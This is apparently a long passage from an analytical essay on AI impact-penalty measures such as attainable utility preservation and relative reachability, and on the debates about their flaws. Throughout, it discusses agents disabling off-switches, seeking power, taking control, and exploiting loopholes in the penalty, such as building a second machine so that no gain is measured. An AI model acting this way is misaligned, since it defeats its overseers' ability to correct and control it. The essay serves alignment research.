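Krakovna's main worry was that penalising gains would severely limit the agent, making it settle for worse solutions than safety required. She argued that low impact is the wrong aim, because the ultimate purpose of building advanced AI is to have a large beneficial impact, and that an impact measure should concentrate on side effects that destroy options. She wanted researchers to look for other ways of keeping agents interruptible before they accepted such a large loss of performance.

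Turner saw part of this drawback as a benefit. He was happy with an agent that wouldn't go far to improve itself, because he hoped to build systems that only answered technical questions and helped researchers design a more robust AI. He also argued that if a measure doesn't penalise gains in power, everything else about it has to be just right, since the agent may become extremely capable.

They did agree that low impact wouldn't be a lasting solution. Turner expected that someone would eventually set the permitted impact too high. On AXRP in 2021, he explained that this was partly why he had become less hopeful about impact penalties for advanced AI. Competing companies would each decide how much impact to allow, and only one of them would have to allow too much. Penalising gains probably makes this problem worse, because the more useful work a penalty prevents, the more a company benefits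 from weakening it.

The experimental evidence on usefulness is encouraging but narrow. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) found that in large grids of living cells, the AUP agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects with only modest overhead. Turner told AXRP that AUP agents sometimes earned more task reward there than agents trained on the task reward alone. No agent could outscore one that had perfectly learned to maximise task reward, so the result must reflect how the agents learned.

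These experiments don't test Krakovna's worry very well. Her worry applies to tasks that the agent does much better by first becoming more capable, such as a research project that requires new instruments. An agent that adds and removes cells in a grid can't build a laboratory or improve its own software. A better test would offer the agent a harmless tool that makes the task much easier, and measure how often it takes the tool as λ increases.

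Krakovna noted that designers can use either measure without settling the disagreement, because they can swap the summary functions. Replacing |Δ| with max(Δ, 0) makes AUP penalise only losses, and the opposite substitution makes RR penalise gains in power too. So the concepts of reachability and attainable utility don't determine which changes to penalise.

### Gains in the agent's own goal

In 2020 Turner proposed a measure that penalises only gains. He had come to think that the worst thing about goal-directed agents was their tendency to seek power, and that an agent would have little reason to harm people except to become better able to achieve its goal. So he dropped the auxiliary goals and measured the agent's ability to achieve the goal its designers gave it.

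This was meant to close a loophole. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on. A very capable agent could build a machine that limits how long the agent can survive whenever it pursues survival, but leaves it free to gain power for its real task. The agent's measured ability to survive would stay the same, and so would the penalty. This doesn't work if the measured goal and the real goal are the same.

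In the final version, V(s) is the most reward the agent can attain for its own goal from state s, and Q(s, ∅) is the most it can attain if it does nothing for one step first:

penalty(s, a) = max( E[V(after a)] − E[V(after ∅)], 0 ) / ( V(s) − Q(s, ∅) )

The numerator is the increase in the agent's future ability, compared with doing nothing. It leaves out the reward from the action itself so that the agent isn't penalised for doing its task well. The denominator is what the agent loses by pausing for a step. Turner added it because a very capable agent may already be close to the most it could achieve, so even a dangerous increase in power would be a small number. If the denominator is zero, doing nothing is already the best action, so the agent does nothing.

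Turner left out losses because they no longer indicated damage. An agent becomes less able to earn more reward after using up a one-off opportunity, and it passes up chances to finish faster when it does its task gently, but neither loss is a reason to penalise it.

He tried the formula in the off-switch environment. The agent disabled the switch only when λ was 0.125 or less, compared with 1 or less for the AUP agent that looked one step ahead. It also incurred no penalty for finishing the level. This is an improvement, but the result comes from the one environment in which gaining ability and doing the wrong thing coincide.

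Krakovna objected that a penalty of this kind can't prevent side effects even in principle, since breaking a vase doesn't make the agent better at its task. Turner replied that he was trying to solve power-seeking in superintelligent systems first. He argued that such a system would avoid breaking vases as long as people had power over it, because it would realise that doing so would get it into trouble. He agreed that the formula was quite wrong for environments like the grids of living cells. Krakovna then described an AI that designs new viruses in a laboratory and accidentally lets one escape, causing a pandemic. If the pandemic doesn't help it design viruses, the penalty is zero. Yet the AI is penalised for reading a biology textbook, because that makes it better at its job. Turner's argument about vases doesn't cover this case, because an agent that wants to stay out of trouble can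 still cause an accident.

She also suspected that the penalty and the task reward were so directly opposed that the agent would either do nothing or pursue its task without restraint, depending on λ. She suggested a test with three possible behaviours: putting a strawberry on a plate, putting it there while taking over the world, and doing nothing. A good measure should produce the first behaviour over some range of λ, instead of switching straight from takeover to inaction.

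The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted that the underlying idea was clear. Turner had compared it to telling a factory manager to make plenty of paperclips this month without increasing production capacity. Shah asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine, make the staff work longer hours, or find a better source of steel. He also asked what it would mean to work towards curing cancer without becoming more able to cure it. Turner still thought the distinction was real, because making ten paperclips a day differs from making ten a day after taking control of a company that could make millions. His example shows that capacity differs from output, but Shah's cases show that what people count as an increase in capacity depends partly on which increases they mind.

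Stuart Armstrong found another way for an agent to avoid the penalty, which is to restrict its own future actions and so change what it can attain. It could build a second machine with the same goal and have that machine delay it briefly if the work finished on time. The delay would cancel the advantage of acting over pausing, so the measured gain would be zero even though the agent had built something powerful. Turner basically agreed, and didn't know whether a design could remove the incentive.

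A designer could combine the approaches by penalising losses across many goals and gains only in the agent's own goal. This would discourage the agent from releasing the virus and from disabling its switch, but not from catching the vase while on an unrelated errand. It would still fail in Krakovna's driving example. Unlike doing nothing, steering keeps the agent able to reach its destination, so the measure would penalise it as a gain in the agent's own goal. The designer would also have to decide which gains are dangerous, which the absolute function was supposed to make unnecessary.

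### Symmetry and naturalness

The absolute function is arguably the more natural one. Turner started from the idea that a bad impact is a decrease in someone's ability to achieve their goals, which suggests that an impact in general is a change in that ability in either direction. This fits the ordinary use of "impact", since winning a house in a raffle affects a person about as much as losing one in a fire. The measure also needs no information about which changes are good. Turner and colleagues describe the AUP penalty as a distance in a space with one dimension for each auxiliary goal, and we normally expect distances to be symmetric.

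Shah had the opposite intuition. He found it really strange to penalise changes in both directions, although he didn't put much weight on the feeling.

Symmetry also doesn't single out the absolute function, since squaring each change treats losses and gains alike too but gives different answers. One change of 0.4 and four changes of 0.1 have the same total under the absolute function, but their squares total 0.16 and 0.04. Setting a equal to b simplifies the formula by removing one arbitrary choice, but someone still has to choose how much large changes count relative to small ones.

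Even if |Δ| is the natural measure of how much an agent has changed things, a designer shouldn't necessarily penalise all of it. The reason for penalising gains was to keep people in control, and whether that reason applies depends on whose abilities the measure tracks. Disabling an off-switch is a gain for the agent but a loss for the people who might want to use the switch, while catching a vase causes no such loss. If the measure tracked people's abilities, penalising only losses would discourage disabling the switch and permit catching the vase. AUP tracks the agent's abilities instead, so it has to penalise gains to account for some of the losses to people that it would otherwise miss.

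## Whether the measure survives a change of description

One of Turner's criteria was that an impact measure should be representation-invariant, giving the same impact however we describe the world. Small failures of invariance may not matter. If a new description multiplies every impact by ten, the designer can divide λ by ten and the agent will behave as before. But failures do matter when a new description changes which of two actions has the higher impact, because the agent may then act differently even though the world is the same.

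### Distances and the weather

Distances can fail this test even for a single box. Suppose the measure adds up the sizes of the changes in the box's coordinates, and the agent moves the box one metre north. If the axes run north and east, the total is 1. If they run north-east and north-west, each coordinate changes by 0.71 and the total is 1.41. For a move of one metre north-east, the total is 1.41 with the original axes and 1 with the rotated ones. So which move has more impact depends on how the designer orients the axes.

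A finer description can hide the difference between a normal act and a catastrophe. In a test Daniel Filan adapted from one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI has to cool a data centre. It can do nothing, cool the centre normally, or start an ice age, which cools it more efficiently. The atmosphere is chaotic, so almost any act soon changes the position of nearly every air molecule. If the measure adds up these changes, normal cooling and an ice age have about the same impact.

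No λ can correct this. Suppose normal cooling earns a reward of 1 and the ice age earns 1.1, and their distances from the baseline are 100 and 100.1. The agent prefers normal cooling to doing nothing only if λ is below 0.01, and it prefers normal cooling to the ice age only if λ is above 1. If the measure compared average temperatures instead, the distances might be 0.1 and 50, and any λ between about 0.002 and 10 would work. (These numbers are invented.)

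Lindner and colleagues point out that a chaotic environment is a problem mainly when it is sensitive to typical actions, such as moving around. If only unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, have chaotic effects, a penalty that deters them interferes little with ordinary work. They add that the problem gets worse as the agent gets better at prediction, because it then foresees more of the changes each step causes. Making the agent worse at prediction isn't a good solution, because it has to foresee side effects to avoid them.

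### Coarse variables and their cost

Armstrong and Levinstein recognised that, physically, everything an AI does or doesn't do has an impact, but some impacts matter little, such as the atoms of the US president ending up slightly to the left of where they would have been. To ignore such differences, they used *coarse-graining*, which means sorting possible worlds into cells and treating all worlds in a cell as equivalent. Two worlds share a cell if they agree on every variable in a long list, so a difference that changes none of these variables doesn't count.

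The variables don't need exact definitions. The closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange could be defined as whatever signal comes down a particular wire, even in worlds where the exchange doesn't exist and the wire carries only noise. Armstrong and Levinstein need a set of variables broad enough that an AI can't gain great power without disturbing some of them. But the designer must also leave some variables out. The AI's own electricity consumption would show at once that it was on, whereas noise in the whole county's consumption might hide the AI's effect.

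The right level of detail also depends on the danger. Average temperature distinguishes normal cooling from an ice age. But in another of Filan's tests, the AI can send hurricanes to industrial countries so that they stop emitting the gases that warm the data centre. The total number of hurricanes stays roughly the same, so a measure that counts them misses the attack, while one that tracks the path of each hurricane registers a large impact whatever the AI does. The designer has to think beforehand of a suitable variable, such as damage to cities.

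Extra variables can also weaken the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein's formula takes the largest difference the AI makes to the probability of any one combination of readings. Suppose the AI makes an ice age certain when it would otherwise have been impossible. If the list records only whether there is an ice age, the penalty is 1. Now add the results of twenty coin tosses that the AI doesn't affect. There are about a million possible sequences of tosses, so the AI changes the probability of each combination by only about one in a million, and the penalty falls to about 0.000001.

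Summing the differences over all combinations would fix this, because the coin tosses would then leave the total unchanged. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that softer versions of their maximum could work. But a sum still grows when the list includes details that the AI affects. If the AI could predict individual molecules, the sum would be near its highest possible value for almost any act.

Lindner and colleagues raise two further problems. Coarse features can still be chaotic, such as the weather in a particular city. An advanced AI might also benefit from changing its features to predict better, and the designer would then no longer control how fine they are.

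Armstrong and Levinstein also looked for a definition that needs no list of variables. If nobody today could tell, from all the evidence, whether a certain person lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had very little impact. They suggest giving an ideal reasoner a growing random sample of data about the future and measuring how much it needs before the data are ten times more likely if the AI was on than if it was not. The less data it needs, the greater the impact. However, a random sample depends on how someone has divided the world into data. If the records contain a million entries about the AI's room and one about the climate, an AI that warms the room will be easier to detect than one that warms the planet.

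### Nine ways to break a vase

Relative reachability (RR) handles the box better than a distance does, because turning the axes doesn't change which states the agent can reach. Adding detail to the description doesn't always change the RR penalty either. Suppose the description of the world with two vases also records whether a lamp is on, and the agent can always switch the lamp on or off. There are now eight states instead of four, and breaking a vase makes four of them unreachable, so the penalty is still 1/2.

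Added detail about the vases themselves is different. Krakovna and colleagues define RR as the average loss of reachability over all states. For an example that isn't in their paper, suppose the agent can break vase 2 into any of nine patterns of shards, and a new description records which one. Vase 2 then has ten possible conditions and vase 1 has two, which makes 20 states, all reachable at the start.

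Breaking vase 1 leaves 10 states reachable, so its penalty is still 1/2. Breaking vase 2 fixes its pattern permanently and leaves only 2 states reachable, so its penalty is 18/20. Only the description has changed, but an agent that had to break one of the vases, and would have been indifferent between them under the old description, now breaks vase 1, even if vase 1 is an heirloom and vase 2 is easy to replace.

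The numbers change again if the agent can break vase 2 but can't control the pattern. If each pattern has a probability of 1/9, the agent could never have been sure of reaching any particular one, so it loses less when the others become impossible. The penalty is now about 0.19 for breaking vase 2 and 0.10 for breaking vase 1. With a thousand equally likely patterns, the penalties are about 0.002 and 0.001. Recording more detail therefore brings the penalty for breaking either vase close to zero when chance picks the pattern, but brings the penalty for vase 2 close to the maximum when the agent picks the pattern.

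Adjusting the weights in the general formula for value-difference measures so that the nine patterns share the weight "vase 2 broken" had before doesn't fix this. Each pattern then counts for a ninth as much, but the penalty for breaking vase 2 rises to 17/18, because the agent still loses eight of the nine patterns as well as the whole vase. Merging the patterns into a single state does work, but this is coarse-graining again, and someone has to decide that the differences between the patterns don't matter, though they might to a mosaic artist.

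### Auxiliary goals in place of variables

Turner made a similar complaint in 2018, arguing that RR needs a sensible way to represent the state of the world and a good measure of distance between states, and that neither may have a simple core. He believed that attainable utility preservation (AUP) did not depend on how the world is represented.

AUP passes the shard test if the designer fixes the auxiliary goals first. Suppose the two goals are to keep vase 1 whole and to keep vase 2 whole. Breaking either vase rules out one of the two goals, whether or not the description records the pattern of the shards. But if the designer gives every state its own random reward, as Turner and his co-authors did in their gridworlds, adding states also introduces new goals. The table assumes the agent can choose the pattern and stay as long as it likes in the best state it can reach. The rows for random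 rewards show the average loss over many such goals.

| Measure and description | Breaking vase 1 | Breaking vase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| RR, each vase whole or broken | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| RR, nine patterns for vase 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| AUP with random rewards, each vase whole or broken | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| AUP with random rewards, nine patterns for vase 2 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| AUP with one goal per whole vase, either description | 0.50 | 0.50 |

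With random rewards, AUP is more sensitive to the shards than RR is. Its penalty for breaking vase 2 is more than six times its penalty for breaking vase 1, while under RR the ratio is less than two.

The auxiliary goals have their own units. Turner and colleagues prove that adding a constant to an auxiliary reward doesn't change the penalty, since the agent receives the constant whether it acts or not. Dividing by the penalty for some mild reference action cancels any rescaling that applies equally to all the auxiliary rewards. But multiplying just one reward by ten makes that goal count ten times as much as before, and dividing by a common unit can't correct this.

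Turner and colleagues also allow the designer to divide the penalty by the total attainable utility, as they did in their experiments. Adding a constant to the auxiliary reward then changes the scaled penalty. Suppose an action lowers the attainable utility for the only auxiliary goal from 10 to 8, for a scaled penalty of 0.2. With their discount factor of 0.996, an extra reward of 1 per step adds 250 to both values without changing the agent's preferences for that goal. The loss is still 2, but the scaled penalty falls to 2/260, or less than 0.01.

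A goal and its opposite also count separately. In the earlier example with the bucket of paint, painting the square leaves "square painted" attainable but rules out "square unpainted". Painting's impact can therefore range from zero, if the list contains only the first goal, to the maximum, if it contains only the second. Turner's list of four goals contained both, so painting had an impact of 1/4 and entering the closet had an impact of 1/2. If we add four more goals, for the square to be unpainted at noon, one, two and three o'clock, painting has the higher impact, because it rules out five of the eight goals and entering the closet rules out two.

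So the choice of goals replaces the choice of variables. This can be an improvement for a designer. Turner and colleagues suggest training an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and using what it learned about those tasks as the auxiliary goals for a more ambitious one. The designer wouldn't have to list the ways a factory can be damaged. But an agent with those goals will treat the factory differently from an agent whose auxiliary goals concern the garden.

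Nayebi's theorems about corrigible agents don't assume any particular auxiliary goals, but they also don't imply that the measured size of an impact is the same whichever goals are used. They concern whether the agent defers to people, tells the truth and leaves its off-switch usable, and the design has a separate reward for each of these.

### Using every goal at once

Turner's original proposal avoided choosing by including every utility function that a computer could evaluate. These functions score histories of what the agent does and observes. Under his "no free attainable utility" theorem, any action that changes how well the agent can achieve its own goal, compared with doing nothing, also changes how well it could achieve some other goal. So unless doing nothing is already best, an agent can't maximise its own goal without changing some other attainable utility.

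One reader of Turner's essay showed that this claim, which sounds like a law about impact, has a very short proof. For any action other than doing nothing, we can define a utility function that is 1 for every history that begins with that action and 0 for every history that begins with doing nothing. The action then changes the attainable utility of that function from 0 to 1. The proof doesn't use the agent's own goal or any effect on the world, so it applies to blinking a light as well as to starting an ice age. The reader also found a gap in Turner's proof. An action can make some favourable outcome for a goal more likely without helping that goal, because it may also make an unfavourable outcome more likely.

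The objection seems right to me, and it removes most of the theorem's value as evidence that the concept is natural. The theorem guarantees that the penalty is never zero for a useful action, but not that larger changes have larger penalties. Turner had partly foreseen the difficulty. He expected such odd goals to penalise all actions about equally, so that dividing by the penalty of a reference action would cancel them out. His long-term penalty also scores goals only on what happens after the plan is over, so a goal that depends only on the first action makes no difference.

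The sum over all goals needs weights too, because there are infinitely many goals. Turner gave each goal a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of the shortest program that computes it. That length depends on the programming language. Switching between two general-purpose languages changes it by at most a fixed number of bits, but if that number is 100, a goal's weight can change by a factor of about 10³⁰.

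A language can make a strange concept look simple. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. For someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", "green" needs a complicated definition that includes a date. Armstrong and Levinstein met the same problem when they considered letting an AI learn a concept of low impact in one situation and apply it in another. A concept such as "if the other AI is off, nothing happens, and if it is on, a nuclear war starts" perfectly fits the situation in which the other AI is off. They wanted to rule out such concepts as artificial but found no easy way to do it.

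### What random and learned goals achieved

If an agent's ability to achieve most goals rose and fell together in practice, the choice of goals would matter much less. Turner suspected that for advanced agents the content of the goals is almost irrelevant, because resources and freedom of action help with nearly all of them. The experiments from 2019 and 2020 partly support this idea.

Five random goals were enough in small gridworlds. Turner and colleagues argue that if the values of different goals were unrelated, a designer would have to draw an enormous number of goals before finding one that resembled "don't have side effects". The agent's time horizon also mattered. With a low discount factor, the auxiliary values depended heavily on the agent's immediate surroundings, so even moving brought a substantial penalty.

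SafeLife, the game of living cells used in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, has billions of states, so the agent couldn't learn the values of rewards assigned at random to each state. Instead, the agent moved at random for 100,000 steps, and the researchers trained a neural network to compress each image the agent saw into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning to predict how much of this reward it could get, then 3.9 million steps learning the task with the AUP penalty.

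The table compares this agent with one that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Task reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns, easy version | Higher | 28% as many |
| Building patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% as many |
| Building patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% as much | 39% as many |
| Removing red cells | About the same | About 75% as many |

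Nobody had told the agent that green cells mattered, so this is evidence that different goals are related. The researchers suspect that destroying a pattern lowers how much value the agent can attain under a wide range of rewards.

They also tried a cruder auxiliary reward, a random weighted sum of the pixels in a shrunken image. If the choice of goal didn't matter, this should have worked about as well. It cut side effects by 48% when new cells appeared at random, but didn't reduce them when the task was to remove red cells. Both kinds of reward used grayscale images, so neither would have directly registered green cells if they had been as bright as the empty background.

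Adding auxiliary goals had reduced side effects in the small gridworlds, but in SafeLife, agents with four or eight auxiliary goals did worse than agents with one. This surprised the researchers, who did not explain it. Compressing the images into more than one number also usually made side effects worse, perhaps because the resulting rewards were harder to learn. The results also seemed to vary with which randomly generated levels the agent trained on.

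In two of the tasks without random new cells, an agent penalized for plain distance from the starting state, which the researchers included for comparison, caused fewer side effects than AUP but earned less reward. Almost nothing moved on its own in those tasks, so the distance closely tracked the change in green cells that the researchers scored. When new cells appeared at random, the agent with the distance penalty wandered and usually earned nothing. A badly chosen description can evidently look good in a test that happens to suit it.

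These experiments are still the standard examples. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (November 2026) cites papers from 2017 to 2020 when it describes research on side effects.

### Steps, units and λ

How time is divided into steps is also part of the description. Suppose a robot moves a chair to change a light bulb and then puts the chair back. Moving the chair lowers the attainable utility of sitting by the window from 1 to 0.8, and putting the chair back raises it to 1 again. If "change the bulb" is one action, the penalty for this goal is zero. If the measure penalises moving the chair and putting it back as separate actions, the total is 0.4.

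Turner noted that dividing a plan more finely can only raise this kind of penalty. He found that reassuring, because he was more worried about penalties that were too lenient. But finer division can raise the penalty too much. He expected most actions to shift the probability of shutdown very slightly, if only through noise. If each step therefore adds 0.001 to the penalty, an hour's work has a total penalty of 0.06 with one-minute steps and 3.6 with one-second steps. Turner later reported that he had tentatively found a version without this effect.

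Finer steps can also make a penalty too small. Turner and colleagues' agent, when it looked only one step ahead, received a penalty of 1 for disabling its off-switch, which was one step's worth of being switched on. If each step were a tenth as long, and the reward and discount were adjusted to match, the penalty would be 0.1, even though the agent would be just as hard to switch off afterwards.

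Turner proposed a physical unit for the size of the penalty. The designer builds a device that uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip when the agent sends a signal. The penalty for sending the signal is the *impact unit*, and the designer allows the agent a budget of N such units. The agent keeps recalculating the unit and uses the smallest positive value found so far. Any action that the agent expects to raise the unit gets a penalty of 1.01, which is more than the agent could ever earn from its task.

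This provides a common scale, but it doesn't determine how many paperclips a vase is worth, which still depends on the goals. A commenter also pointed out that people might be used to the paperclip device, while any other action would make them slightly more likely to switch the agent off. Nearly every action except making paperclips would then carry too high a penalty.

If the impact measure has no physical unit, λ has to convert between impact and task reward, which Lindner and colleagues explain may be in unrelated units. The obvious method is to start with a λ so large that the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a designer might lower λ a million times without effect and then, at the next step, jump past the safe range into dangerous behaviour. There may also be no safe range, because every useful action might have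 a large impact if people would report and discuss anything the AI did, and this would influence economic policy and the future of AI.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* replaces this search with a rule that adjusts λ after every action:

new λ = old λ + η(loss − α)

The loss measures how bad the outcome was, from 0 to 1. α is the average loss the designer will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a complete failure raises λ by 0.095 and each harmless action lowers it by 0.005, so 19 harmless actions cancel one failure. In tests on coding tasks and text-based games, the rate of violations came close to the chosen target.

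This handles an unknown common unit well, and the method needs no separate scale factor. But it can't correct the relative units of the scores that make up the penalty. A reviewer that scores actions from 0 to 100 may outweigh dozens that score them from 0 to 1. The guarantee also covers only the outcomes that the designer's loss function counts. λ rises only after one of these outcomes has happened, which is reasonable for bugs in code but not for a catastrophe such as an ice age.

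### Pedestrians and pigeons

Krakovna's 2020 example of a car heading towards a pedestrian led to a dispute about whether impact measures need *semantic structure*, meaning information about what the things in the world are. Stuart Armstrong contrasted hitting the pedestrian with making a pigeon fly away. Both are delayed effects of driving, but only hitting the pedestrian matters much.

Krakovna replied that the example doesn't show a need for semantic structure. The baseline should give the agent a reason to undo any delayed effect, and the deviation measure should determine which effects are large. She argued that RR and AUP can do this because hitting a pedestrian eliminates more options than startling a pigeon.

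Another researcher, who had worked on penalties for lost options, gave the example of a vehicle that has to run over one person, some number of pigeons or some number of cats. People have definite views about these choices, and he doubted that a designer could reproduce them by adjusting a few constants in a formula about options. Turner agreed that preventing ordinary side effects, at least, would require semantic structure. He added that some effects are too distant to change the agent's own options, so AUP won't penalize the agent for causing a vase to break on the other side of the planet.

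The shard example also counts against Krakovna's reply. Whether the pedestrian's death eliminates more options than the pigeon's flight depends on which options the description separates. In a description that records every feather and air current, the pigeon's flight also makes an enormous number of states unreachable. Krakovna gets the answer she wanted only if the description merges most of the pigeon's possible positions while keeping apart the different things the pedestrian might have gone on to do. Someone has to choose those groupings, even if the formula has no terms for people or birds.

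Krakovna clarified that she wanted to use as little semantic structure as possible and had never meant that it was unnecessary. She thought that an agent might learn much of it without explicit instruction, for instance by observing how people have arranged the world, and then use it to set the weights in the deviation measure. The other researcher answered that such a method would still contain a lot of semantic structure. If the agent learns from a button that its owner presses to show disapproval, the signal is a single bit, but it depends on what the owner knows about people, cats and pigeons.

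## Whether impact can be defined without human values

A designer who makes a pedestrian's death count for more than a pigeon's flight has put some human values into the impact measure. Researchers hoped to avoid this because they wanted a safeguard that would work even if the agent had learned people's values wrongly. If a cleaning robot has wrongly learned that nobody cares about a river, and the impact penalty uses the same learned values, the robot can pour bleach into the river without losing any reward.

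### Objective, safe and useful

Rohin Shah argued in 2019 that an impact measure will struggle to be objective, safe and useful at once. He called a measure objective if it doesn't depend on human values, safe if it prevents any catastrophe, and useful if the AI can still do things people want. He thought existing proposals were clearly meant to be objective and safe but usually included little discussion of usefulness.

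His example was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. People mostly admired it, but if they had cared enough about human superiority at games, the defeat would have been a catastrophe. The program makes the same moves in either case, so a measure with no information about values has to give it the same impact. Such a measure must either permit AlphaGo even where it would be a catastrophe or forbid it even in the actual world, where it was harmless.

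This works as an argument against a measure that would be safe whatever people valued, but it doesn't rule out one that is safe given what people do value. Turner's reply relied on that distinction. Someone who loses to a program can still pursue nearly every other goal, and can get back to winning by switching the program off. Turner argued that actual catastrophes destroy the ability to pursue many different goals. A person could in principle want never to lose even once, but Turner thought our goals "are simply not of this form".

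Wei Dai, another participant in these discussions, suggested a goal that does seem to have this form: never to cause an instance of extreme suffering, including in a computer simulation. A single instance would violate the goal permanently, and an agent could cause one in a simulation without reducing anyone's ability to do anything else.

Turner granted that impact measures do nothing about suffering inside an agent's own computations, which he considered a separate problem. But he doubted that people's goal is for extreme suffering never to happen, because it already has and people still care about preventing more. Dai answered that humanity might especially want to avoid being responsible for such suffering, and that a superintelligent AI could cause far worse suffering than any in history.

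Dai seems right here. Even if people want as little suffering as possible rather than none, each instance is a permanent loss to them, and still being able to prevent the next one doesn't undo it. In 2020 Turner defended his view more fully, writing that much of what people care about seems to add up across time and space, so a bad event in one place doesn't stop them from making things better in another. That is plausible, but it is a claim about human values, so the case for trusting a formula that leaves those values out still depends on what they are like.

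Dai also worried that an AI whose only safeguard is a measure that prevents catastrophes may still do a lot of smaller damage. People might accept that risk for work that reduces the danger of extinction, but not for inventing a better widget or helping someone get ahead in life.

### Why some events are a big deal

In *Reframing Impact*, a series of illustrated essays from 2019 and 2020, Turner asked why people feel that some events are a big deal, rather than how much an event changes the world. He answered that an event has an impact on someone when it changes that person's ability to get what they want.

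Turner argued for this with thought experiments about Pebblehoarders, robots that care only about collections of pebbles. If all the pebbles on their planet turned into blocks of obsidian, it would be a disaster for them but only a curiosity to us. We would care if someone were torturing humans on a distant planet, but the Pebblehoarders wouldn't. An asteroid hitting Earth, however, would be a big deal for both humans and Pebblehoarders living there, because being killed would stop them from collecting pebbles or doing almost anything else. He calls the part of an impact that depends on having particular goals *value impact*, and the part that matters to nearly any agent in the same position *objective impact*.

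"Objective" here means independent of the agent's goals, but not of its location. In *Deducing Impact*, Turner (2019) imagines the Sun exploding, which would end almost anyone's plans on Earth but wouldn't disturb an alien asleep near another star. He adds that impact is comparative. Learning that the Sun won't explode would be a very big deal to people who had grown up expecting it to, but it changes nothing for us.

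Physical change matters only through its effect on these abilities. Rearranging stars that nobody can ever reach would be an enormous change with no impact on us, while losing your keys can ruin your day. One event can also have opposite impacts on different creatures. When the sea covers a forest, deer lose the ability to live there and fish gain it, so we can't say how the flood affects survival without saying whose survival we mean.

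If this account is right, a value-agnostic measure can capture at most the objective part of impact. The torture on the distant planet has a large value impact on us, but it needn't change what agents in general can do. The same is true of Dai's example of suffering in a simulation.

Readers tested Turner's answer, given in his essay *Attainable Utility Theory*, with their own examples. To one reader the claim seemed to be a tautology, and Turner agreed that it was. He said it was still worth stating because earlier writing had focused on how to avoid disturbing the environment, while we actually want the AI to leave us able to get what we want.

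Another reader imagined the destruction of an alien planet that nobody can reach and whose joys and sufferings exactly cancel out by your own moral standards. Losing the planet doesn't affect your ability to get what you want, but the reader still felt it was a big deal. Turner replied that it didn't feel impactful to him, only like learning a fact. He said the same of a taxi driver hearing where a passenger wants to go, which changes everything the driver does next but not how well the driver does.

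Replies like these make the account hard to refute, because Turner relies on introspection to decide which feelings count as impact. In 2020 he was 95% confident that the account described how people feel impacted. He may well be right for most people and most events, but even if people agree about the feeling, a designer still needs a formula for measuring impact.

The formula for attainable utility preservation (AUP) also measures something slightly different from the impact people feel. In a note to the series, Turner wrote that felt impact seems to track what people expect to achieve given how they will really act, whereas the values in AUP assume the best possible actions. Suppose you have forgotten the combination to your safe. Finding it on a piece of paper would matter a lot to you, but it would hardly change the optimal value, because the best possible sequence of actions already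 includes dialling the right number at once. Turner said that nobody knew how to formalise the way people predict their own actions here.

### The agent's ability in place of ours

Turner's account of impact is about the abilities of whoever the event affects, but AUP measures the agent's own abilities. On AXRP, Turner said that when he wrote the first AUP paper, he could explain only informally why this should work. Abilities often rise and fall together, since an agent that dies can't do anything and an agent that becomes faster can do many things better. He wrote a later paper on power partly to find out what about the world makes this true.

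Turner's own essays contain a case in which you lose the ability to do things yourself while another agent keeps the ability to help you. You have built a settlement, and a rival takes it over, fortifies it and hires guards to keep you out. The rival can now farm the land, trade its goods, or leave and let you have it back. So the rival is at least as able as before to give you what you want, but you can hardly do anything with the land yourself. Turner points out that being able to help you doesn't mean the rival will.

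An AI that seizes control is in the rival's position. Suppose a designer somehow included the true human goal among the auxiliary goals. The AI's ability to achieve that goal might well increase when it took over, so including the goal doesn't help a measure that penalises only losses in the AI's own ability. AUP would penalise this takeover only because it penalises gains as well as losses.

Penalising gains doesn't cover every case, though. Turner describes a traumatic event that leaves humans unable to get what they want but has no effect on trout or AIs. He uses it to argue that human psychology, rather than human values, is fragile. But the event also does terrible harm without changing an AI's own abilities, so AUP would assign it no impact.

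Turner's answer to the general problem relied on his conjecture that agents with the wrong goals cause catastrophes mainly by seeking power (TurnTrout, 2020, *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*). If the conjecture is true, a designer could prevent most catastrophes by making the agent avoid gaining power, without telling it who we are or what we want.

In 2020 Turner gave the conjecture a probability of 70%. If it was true, he was 85% confident that an agent which was actually penalised for changes in its power would avoid catastrophe. Together these imply a probability of about 60% that both claims are true, without accounting for whether anyone can turn "don't gain power" into a formula. He has since attached a warning to the essay because it treats reward functions as specifying an agent's goals, which he now considers a misconception. The conjecture might still hold, since it is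 about what agents want, but subtracting a penalty from the reward doesn't guarantee that the agent will want to avoid the penalty.

He also listed exceptions. An AI that mismanages a power grid could trigger a nuclear war without gaining any power. And the conjecture is about a single capable AI, so it leaves out what might happen when many people deploy similar systems.

### Losing control gradually

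The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought the scenario with many systems was the likely one. In his default bad future, increasingly powerful AI makes the world change faster and become more complicated, and people understand less and less of what is happening. They have to rely on AI to achieve anything, and so lose the ability to choose their own direction. This might end in a sudden disaster, but not because someone asked an AI to have a small impact and it had a large one.

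Christiano wanted AI to do work with large effects, such as designing and enforcing agreements between countries, predicting the consequences of new technology and improving institutions. He asked in what sense terrible outcomes involve more objective impact than this work.

Turner replied that an impact measure would limit how much each agent could change the world. He added that, with a good measure, the combined impact of several agents would not exceed the sum of their budgets. This limit is weaker than it sounds, because the sum grows with each added agent and companies can always add more. Ten thousand agents that each stay within a budget of 1 can have a total impact of 10,000.

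Christiano did see one situation in which we would need low impact. If everyone had the technology to transform the world quickly but had decided not to use it, the main worry would be transforming the world by accident. He thought this situation was quite unlikely.

His objection doesn't show that impact has no definition. By Turner's account, people who gradually lose control of their future suffer an enormous impact, because they become much less able to get what they want. But each action may cause only a tiny part of that loss, and people may have asked for many of the actions. A penalty that compares each action with doing nothing, and is based only on the acting agent's abilities, would probably miss most of the loss.

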